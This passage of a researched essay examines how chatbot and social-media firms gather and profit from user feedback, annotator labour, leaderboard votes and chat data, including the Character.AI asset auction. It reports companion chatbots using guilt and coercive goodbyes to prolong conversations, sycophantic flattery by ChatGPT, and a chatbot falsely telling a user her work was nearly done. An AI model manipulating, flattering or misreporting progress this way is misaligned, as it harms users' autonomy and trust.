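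Timing may also account for part of the difference, because the published comparison pools all the months. The share of positive marks rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. From June to October 2025, the average was about 83%. If most of the risky conversations came from those months, their share of positive marks would be about three points above the overall average even if users rated them no differently from other conversations at the time.

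### Would a reward model favour these replies?

Anthropic trains Claude on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a model told to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among its picks as the samples grew.

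These replies did not become much more or less common. The reward model therefore favored them less than the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not filter them out, even when better replies were available. The test used invented conversations designed to cause problems, so it is weak evidence of how often this matters in ordinary use.

The published examples also raise doubts about what counts as disempowering. In one, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both replies say no and suggest what to say. One gives firm instructions, and the reward model scored it 1.25. The other adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going, and the reward model scored it 0.56. The grader, another Claude model, classed the first as disempowering, yet a parent dealing with a tantrum could reasonably prefer it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge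 that their grader was noisy and sometimes separated replies with identical advice because one included a phrase such as "but you know best".

The most serious objection to reading the ratings as a warning is that people may know they are handing over a decision and be glad to. Patients defer to doctors, and an exhausted person may want to be told to eat lunch. The researchers accept that deferring is not harmful in itself and that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their definition depends on whether the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values. A thumbs-up comes too early to show whether either has happened.

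### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Unlike a thumbs-up, a count of messages or minutes doesn't record approval, as research on companion apps shows. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly with a companion and then said it was leaving. On five popular apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional tactics to prolong the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a well-being app, never used such tactics.

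The cause is unclear. Chai's 2023 training rule would have encouraged such replies, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five, so that kind of reward can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and varied how it replied to the goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the same exchanges, except that the neutral reply was blander, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

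| The chatbot's answer to "goodbye" | Further messages per person | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and says no | 1.59 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| It says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

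Every manipulative answer kept people talking longer than the neutral one, but not necessarily because they wanted to stay. In a sample of 250 of the continued conversations, three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving, and many replied only out of politeness. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral farewell.

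If people do what they say they will, needy or coercive answers would lose a company customers. Promising one more thing worked best and did not raise people's intention to quit. But people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, so a company could detect the problem by asking about it directly, but not by watching usage or cancellations. The harm in any one case is small, at about 80 extra seconds. De Freitas and colleagues did not test what happens when an app does this every day.

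### Daily users who feel more capable

Ratings can miss benefits as well as the harms that the studies so far look for. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Most commonly, they said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Koh, whose son is autistic, had learned enough to judge whether a clinician knew the subject. Charmaine believed that better emails and preparation had won her more respect and higher pay.

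People did not form these overall views by adding up their reactions to individual replies. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She would presumably have given that conversation a thumbs-down, but she kept using the chatbot because it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

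Not everyone felt more capable. Isaac, who used AI only to look things up, noticed no change. Lila got stuck revising emails over and over and came to believe ChatGPT's versions were always better than hers. Travis valued the help with data analysis but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried he was "getting dumb".

The study can't establish that the gains were real. It did not include people who had tried chatbots and given up, and Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research and employed four of its nine authors. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory, or may come at the expense of skills that people will need later. But the interviews do provide users' own views of months of use, which a thumbs-up or a single transcript can't.

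The people who gained the most had unstable lives and little support. Angela, for example, had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes and leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues treat this kind of vulnerability and reliance as warning signs, and found that the risk of disempowerment rose with both. The two findings are compatible because people with nobody else to ask have the most to gain from good advice, but are also the least likely to have a friend tell them when the advice is bad.

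## Who supplies the judgements, and who profits from them?

AI companies get human judgements from paid annotators, from volunteers who vote on public comparison sites, and from the people who use their products. Volunteers and users mostly get free or cheap access to chatbots, and the companies that collect their reactions use them to improve products, sell services or choose advertisements. In 2026 a bankrupt chatbot company put its users' conversations up for auction.

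### Paid annotators

Laboratories buy much of their annotator feedback from intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit contractors, set them tasks and check the results. According to Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, Mercor's contractors are often specialists in fields such as law or medicine, who rate a model's answers or show it a better approach.

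Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from developers of large general-purpose models, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. The remaining third has to cover Mercor's staff and computing as well as any profit.

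Mercor forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then get at most 44% of revenue. Their hourly pay would not have to fall, because Mercor also plans to earn more from simulated software in which AI agents practise tasks.

Relying on a few customers is risky. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor still raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

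*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's announcement of that investment, reports that the company's network has more than five million experts. Only about 30,000 of them, fewer than one in 150, work in a given week, according to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026). If that weekly number held through the first half of 2026, contractors earned an average of about $525 a week, though pay varied very widely.

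Revenue figures for Mercor's rivals are less reliable. Latka, a data aggregator, gives undated estimates of $1.2 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion in June 2025, and Google and OpenAI were soon reported to be ending their work with it. Google and OpenAI had reason to worry about their competitor's stake because a supplier of training data learns what its customers are trying to improve.

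### What annotators earn

Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. But these are the best-paid specialists. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, the median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The survey also describes unpaid training, long waits for tasks and sudden loss of access to work. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, but the report also notes that workers value the flexibility.

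Pay can be far lower outside rich countries. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the work can stop at any time. Katya, a writer who appears under a pseudonym in the 凤凰网 feature, had lost her content-marketing work to AI. An advertisement for jobs paying from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's website, but it looked suspicious and she left. Some weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor and accepted it. An AI system interviewed her, and she had to install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred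 people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging other answers. Managers didn't tell her whose model it was or what the project was for. She liked the work and thought it well paid. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

Katya's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction meeting. She graded real people's conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently from users in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. Katya was paid to judge conversations that the users had supplied for free, so one piece of training data can draw on both paid workers and unpaid users.

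Many people who take this work have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who need extra money, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Several disputes have reached courts and regulators. Contractors in California sued Scale in 2024 and 2025 and Surge in 2025, arguing that they should have been treated and paid as employees. Both companies rejected the claims. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports that Scale faced accusations in October 2026 of spying on its workers. That month, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law about Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors. It alleges that Outlier tracks workers through third parties, demands invasive biometric checks and ignores workers' requests for their own data. Hetzscholdt's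 *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, describes the evidence of tracking and unanswered requests as strong, but the biometric allegations as needing more investigation.

### Free votes on LMArena

Visitors to LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, type a question and get replies from two unnamed models. They vote for the better reply, and the site then reveals the models' names. LMArena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, much as developers do for a reward model, except that it gives each model a single score rather than scoring each reply. It rescales the scores so that a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of contests, excluding ties.

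Voters get free use of leading models. The Berkeley researchers who founded the site turned it into a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers that September. By January 2026 the company reported annualized sales of more than $30 million, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Developers also benefit from publicity when their models rank high.

Singh and colleagues argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies had unfair advantages. LMArena let developers test models privately before release and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, enough to suggest that the top variant would win 53% of contests against its equals.

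Large companies also received more data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. Developers can train their models on the questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

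LMArena replied that any developer could use private testing, that it had announced the policy in 2024, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. It also objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so improvement on it did not show that a model would win more human votes. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

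The reply is partly right about luck, because new votes after a release will gradually correct a score that was too high by chance. But they won't correct for a developer picking the variant that best suits LMArena's voters, since that variant really does win more votes, whether or not it is a better model for anyone else.

Llama 4 is the clearest example. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Maverick model had scored 1,417 and placed second on LMArena, but the version tested there was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and its replies were long and full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also tightened its own rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the replies. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions. When the Maverick that developers could download was later added to the ranking, it placed about 32nd.

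By then LMArena had a way to correct for style. Since August 2024 it had offered a second ranking, which adds a term for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sA − sB) + c × (style of A − style of B)]))

Here s is a model's score with the effect of style removed, and c measures how much voters favour longer or more heavily formatted replies. If A's extra length adds 0.4 to the bracket, A will win 60% of votes against a model with the same s. The ordinary ranking would put A ahead, but the two models would tie in the corrected one.

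When LMArena introduced the correction for length and formatting, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold type. The correction can go too far when a longer reply wins because it is more useful. It can also leave large effects uncorrected. It moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, so most of the gap between that version and the released one came from something other than length and formatting, possibly tone. LMArena later made the corrected ranking its default.

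*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that sites like this measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model does in long or consequential tasks. That seems right about what voters can judge in a minute or two, but the ratings would still be useful to a developer whose customers mostly ask typical questions.

### What companies may do with ordinary chats

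Ordinary users supply the most material, and the terms they accept determine what happens to it. The table lists the main terms that companies had published for adults' personal accounts by early 2026. The companies revise these terms often.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Turn off a setting, or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
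| Claude (Anthropic) | The user chooses, but the switch was already on when existing users got the question | Turn it off | Up to five years with permission; without it, normally up to 30 days after deletion |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while it is saving activity | Turn off saved activity | 18 months unless the user changes this; up to three years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Meta AI | Yes | No general opt-out in the United States; Europeans can object | No fixed period |

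Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on customers' chats. It then moved closer to other companies' practice, saying the data would help make its models safer and more capable. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that people resumed.

OpenAI says on its help pages that if someone who has opted out of training gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation with the rating, for up to five years. Users may not realise that rating one answer can share everything they wrote before it.

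Businesses get better terms than individual users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on business customers' data unless those customers agree, but people who pay for personal subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro have the same training terms as free users.

Courts can also override retention periods. For several months in 2025, the court in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI made the company keep chats that users had deleted. And deleting a chat doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

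### Advertising in chatbots

A conversation can also show what someone might buy. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Users could not opt out, although Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising. Meta did not at first introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

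OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free version and on Go, its cheapest subscription. It matched them to the subject of the conversation and, unless the user turned personalisation off, to earlier chats. OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence answers. It also promised to show advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and ruled out advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

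The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to keep people talking, when the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It also ran television commercials in which chatbots slipped sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out that practice. He also said that advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use AI.

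Keeping advertisements out of the answers protects users from one obvious abuse, but a company that shows advertisements in conversations still earns more when people chat more. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's assurance that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, because they can see the advertisements but not the rewards used in training. Anthropic's promise removes only one incentive to encourage more use, since a company that relies on subscriptions also wants customers to keep coming back.

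### Character.AI's conversations at auction

All these terms describe what a company intends to do while it is in business, but a company that runs out of money may try to sell its assets. In 2021, former Google researchers founded Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to fictional characters, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell or license substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

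In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the chatbot service. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some debts. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret. The sale would include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, along with internet addresses, location data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the agreement also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from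 users.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' chats. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to people registered as minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), and some children had talked to the chatbots about self-harm and suicide. The coalition argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data and that bankruptcy did not release it from state privacy law, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. The attorneys general wanted the court to reject the terms,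 or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with an improved bid. Character.AI values the bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The backer turned out to be Octave Fund I, a venture fund that owns all of the buyer, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain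 legal claims.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service, and user information is moving with it so people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The brand, apps and AI models are also moving, but the accounts and data of users under 18 are not. The company also says the buyer is committed to keeping its privacy standards, but doesn't say in its announcement whether the contract now requires this.

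The company has a point, since users who want to keep talking to a favourite character need the new owner to have their old chats. The individual conversations also seem to have been worth little. If the buyer gets about 19 million American accounts for $32 million, it pays about $1.70 per account, including the brand, the software and the models.

Excluding minors addresses only part of the objection, and its effectiveness depends on how well Character.AI knows its users' ages. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are now adults whose accounts will presumably move. Adults' conversations about illness or suicide are just as sensitive, and the announcement makes no exception for them.

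Leaving out the chats also doesn't settle what happens to models that may have learned from them. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that some of the company's training data may have been collected or used illegally, and that the court should halt the sale of both data and models until it knows how Character.AI built them. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

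## Is it acceptable to build a business on people's reactions and judgements?

Character.AI's customers accepted the company's terms when they signed up, then wrote to invented characters for comfort or fun. Investors later bid for the service that held their chats. Critics doubt that accepting terms settles whether a company may profit from what people write, rate and watch. Defenders answer that people got something they wanted and were free to leave.

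### Consent and surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case against building a business on people's reactions in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She begins with Google's early search engine, which recorded what people searched for and clicked, and used the records to improve its results. Zuboff accepts this use because the people who supplied the data benefited from it. She objects to Google's decision in the early 2000s, under pressure from investors, to use records it didn't need for search to predict which advertisements people would click. She calls these extra records "behavioural surplus". Surveillance capitalism is the business of collecting this surplus, using it to predict what people will do, and selling the predictions to companies that want to influence their behaviour.

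Zuboff thinks people can't meaningfully consent to having a business built on their reactions and judgements. They don't know what a company infers about them, the terms are long and change often, and refusing can mean giving up services they need for work or school.

Her distinction is useful for chatbots. A thumbs-down that helps OpenAI fix a bad answer resembles Google's early use of clicks. When Meta uses a chat about hiking to pick advertisements for boots, that is a clear case of surplus. But the distinction is harder to apply when a company trains a chatbot to bring people back, because the company may describe the same change as both a better product and higher retention.

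In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow replied that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies say about their powers of persuasion. He thinks their power comes mainly from monopoly, which would make competition law the right remedy. Defenders also point to what users gain. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered Americans money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

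These replies weaken the claim that users lose out, but not the complaint about consent. A surgeon who performs a useful operation without asking has still wronged the patient. A clear way to refuse would do much more to resolve the complaint about consent, so it is weaker against chatbots with a working opt-out than against Meta AI, which gives Americans no general way to refuse training.

### Data as labour

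Other critics accept the trade in data but object that users aren't paid for it. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economists Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and two colleagues argue that companies treat data as a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. The five writers propose treating it as work instead, so that users would get a share of the income and some recognition, and would have a reason to supply better data. They blame the lack of payment partly on the market power of a few large buyers, and suggest that users form unions to bargain with these buyers.

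Katya's second job for Mercor shows why the argument is appealing. The conversations she graded were as necessary to the training data as her grades, but only she was paid.

Defenders reply that users receive free services in return. The money at stake per person is also modest. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Roughly 3.5 billion people use one of its apps each day, so if Meta had no costs and gave them all its revenue, each would get about $57 a year. Americans would have a claim to more, because advertisers pay more to reach them.

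The price of one person's contribution would be lower still. A reward model trained on a million replies would be almost the same without any one user's ratings, so a company bargaining with each user separately would have to offer almost nothing. Because all the ratings together are worth a great deal, a union could get a better price than its members could alone.

Payment could also spoil the data. Meta's researchers value hearts because people give them unprompted, and someone paid a cent per heart would give many just for the money. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues are probably right that pay improves careful work such as translating or labelling, but it would make spontaneous reactions less informative.

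### Fair deals and desperate customers

A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined such cases in *Exploitation* (1996). Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and charges ten times the usual fee. The motorist is better off paying than freezing, but most people would say the driver took advantage.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, describe chatbot users in a similar position. They studied 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. One couldn't afford a $200 therapy session, or even the reduced rate from the online therapy company BetterHelp. Others had lost their therapists when they moved, or didn't want to tire their friends with their problems.

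Many of these people understood the chatbots' faults. They called the flattery "glazing", and some wrote standing instructions against it. One told a chatbot to end the conversation and ask nothing more, but it replied anyway, saying it wouldn't bother her. They kept using the chatbots because giving them up meant losing support that was cheap and always available. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that continued use shows a lack of alternatives and shouldn't count as acceptance. If they are right, frequent return visits are weak evidence that people approve of how a chatbot treats them.

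Chatbot companies can answer that they didn't cause the shortage of therapists, and that the participants described real help. Both points are true and make a good argument against taking the chatbots away, but they don't justify every feature. A chatbot could let people say goodbye and still be available at three in the morning. The study can't show how common such reliance is, because its 18 participants were all regular users. Vecchione and colleagues also accept that some of the flattery may be an accident of training rather than a design choice.

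### Profiting from weaknesses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Critics say engagement-driven products make money by feeding desires that people wish they didn't have, as moreish content does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition encourages companies to profit from people's weaknesses even if nobody in the industry is wicked, because a company that refuses will lose business to one that does. On this view, persuading a single company to behave ethically would achieve little.

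Defenders of these businesses doubt that an outsider can tell which desires a person would disown. Someone who says on a survey that they should watch fewer silly videos may just be giving the respectable answer. The economists' principle of consumer sovereignty holds that people's own choices should decide what companies produce. The case for it is that people know their own circumstances best, and that they have to give something up when they make a choice but not when they state an opinion. Overriding their choices for their own good is paternalism, and those who do it tend to be educated professionals with particular tastes.

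This is a strong argument against banning things, but it is less useful for deciding how to rank a feed, because every feed has some order and the choice can't be left wholly to the user. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this point about defaults in *Nudge* (2008). When X weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like, it is making a choice for its users.

People's choices also depend on what other people do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks, and then how much they would pay for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up.

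| App | Payment needed to quit alone | Amount they would pay for everyone to quit |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

These averages suggest that many students used the apps because their friends did, and would have preferred a world without the apps. An economist who looked only at the first column would have concluded that the apps made the students better off. The finding doesn't obviously extend to chatbots, since one person gains little from other people's use of ChatGPT.

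The consumer sovereignty argument doesn't account for people other than the consumer. When a chatbot assures Maya that she did nothing wrong, her sister misses out on an apology and has no way to rate the response.

### Paternalism and popularity

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to respect both users' choices and their longer-term interests. They think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding or summarising but a poor one for advice about someone's life, and they want companies to offer an optional mode for such advice. Users would choose whether the assistant carried out requests, thought with them or challenged them, and could overrule it when it disagreed.

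They also set out the objections fairly. Training on preferences produces assistants that most people find pleasant and useful, while an assistant trained to improve its users may seem preachy and drive them away, in which case it does them no good. OpenAI saw some of this when it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 and customers complained that the new model was cold.

Anderson and colleagues answer that the ordinary mode would still be available. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because labels and default settings steer people. Their answer works for people who know they want to be challenged, but those who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask for it.

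A chatbot needs enough users to be worth running, but that doesn't mean its developer should make it as popular as possible. A doctor also needs patients to come back, but can keep them without prescribing whatever they ask for.

### Judgement as something to manage

Another objection would apply even if users were well paid and better off. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished between engaging with someone as a person who has reasons and regarding them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A friend who thinks Maya is wrong about her sister tells her why, whereas a company that tests which reply she will rate highest is interested in her judgement only as a score to raise.

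Defenders can point out that performers do this too. Comedians try out jokes on small audiences and keep the ones that get laughs, and nobody thinks this insults the audience. The objection has little force against a feed of funny videos, which are meant to get laughs, but more against a chatbot that people consult about their marriages, because advice isn't meant to win approval.

Defenders also see feedback as a way for ordinary people to correct experts, as in April 2025, when complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

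However, that episode supports the narrower claim that ordinary people can correct experts when a company listens to what they say as well as counting their clicks and ratings. Users' choices and return visits had favoured the flattering model, and users exposed the problem through written complaints. Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint gives a reason that other people can check. Someone who enjoys a false compliment also won't press thumbs-down.

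### What companies say they are for

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal isn't "to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful.

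The figures OpenAI publicises mostly fit the last part of the statement. It regularly announces how many people use ChatGPT each week, and within three months of the post its staff had a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5%. Neither figure contradicts the claim about time spent, since a person can come back every day for only two minutes.

OpenAI has published one measure closer to its stated aim. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to judge from each user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied them. Exchanges rated good outnumbered those rated bad by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. This measure is better than counting visits, but it still records a reaction within the conversation, so a user who liked being flattered would count as satisfied. To test its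 statement, OpenAI would have to ask people later whether they had done what they came for, and publish the answers.

Meta has publicly treated time spent as evidence of quality. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had improved quality so much that time spent rose 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter. Critics dispute that more use means better quality. But Meta has sometimes accepted less use. In early 2018, Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Companies evidently can give up engagement when they think it is bad for users or for the business, but outsiders usually can't tell which reason led to the decision.

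### Users who want validation, and users who suspect it

Users disagree about flattery. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the Reddit discussion they collected expressed positive feelings about ChatGPT's agreeableness, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. These figures are rough because they counted with word lists.

One supporter, who claimed to work in mental health, thought the affirmation could help heal wounds in a person's identity. Another compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. The comparison is only partly right, because Rogers also asked therapists to be genuine, and accepting a person doesn't require agreeing with everything they say.

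Other users thought the flattery was meant to keep people subscribing, and compared it to the design of social networks. One cited leaked instructions that told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". Those instructions show that OpenAI chose a tone deliberately, but not that it chose flattery to make money. The April update suggests that OpenAI didn't set out to make the model flatter users, but released it partly because its usage figures were good.

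People react differently to knowing about the flattery. One Reddit user lost all motivation for a project after deciding that ChatGPT's praise for it had been a design choice. In *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, Caddy (2026) describes meeting people who love the constant praise that she dislikes. The defenders' best example is someone who sees through the flattery and enjoys it anyway, because that person isn't being deceived. But they might still make worse decisions after hearing it.

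### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Others would continue even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

| Question | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| Can companies change what people want, or only predict it? | Fact |
| Would users choose a blunter chatbot after living with both kinds? | Fact |
| Did a company know that a feature was harmful? | Fact, mostly in internal records |
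| When someone's impulses and plans conflict, which should a product serve? | Autonomy |
| Does agreeing to terms that nobody reads count as consent? | Autonomy |
| Is it unfair to profit from someone's unpaid ratings if they also benefit? | Exploitation |
| Is comfort worth having if it rests on a false belief? | Welfare |

People often argue about the first group when they disagree about the others. Zuboff's complaint about consent would still apply if researchers showed tomorrow that every ChatGPT user was happier for using it. A critic concerned with welfare could still object to something every user had given full and informed consent to, as many people do with gambling.

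### American trials over addictive design

American courts have mostly considered deception and harm to children, which avoids the hardest questions about adults' choices. Plaintiffs also had a legal reason to challenge the design of social networks rather than the posts, since Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta in a state case accusing the company of misleading the public about dangers to children (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost,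 *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and AP (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

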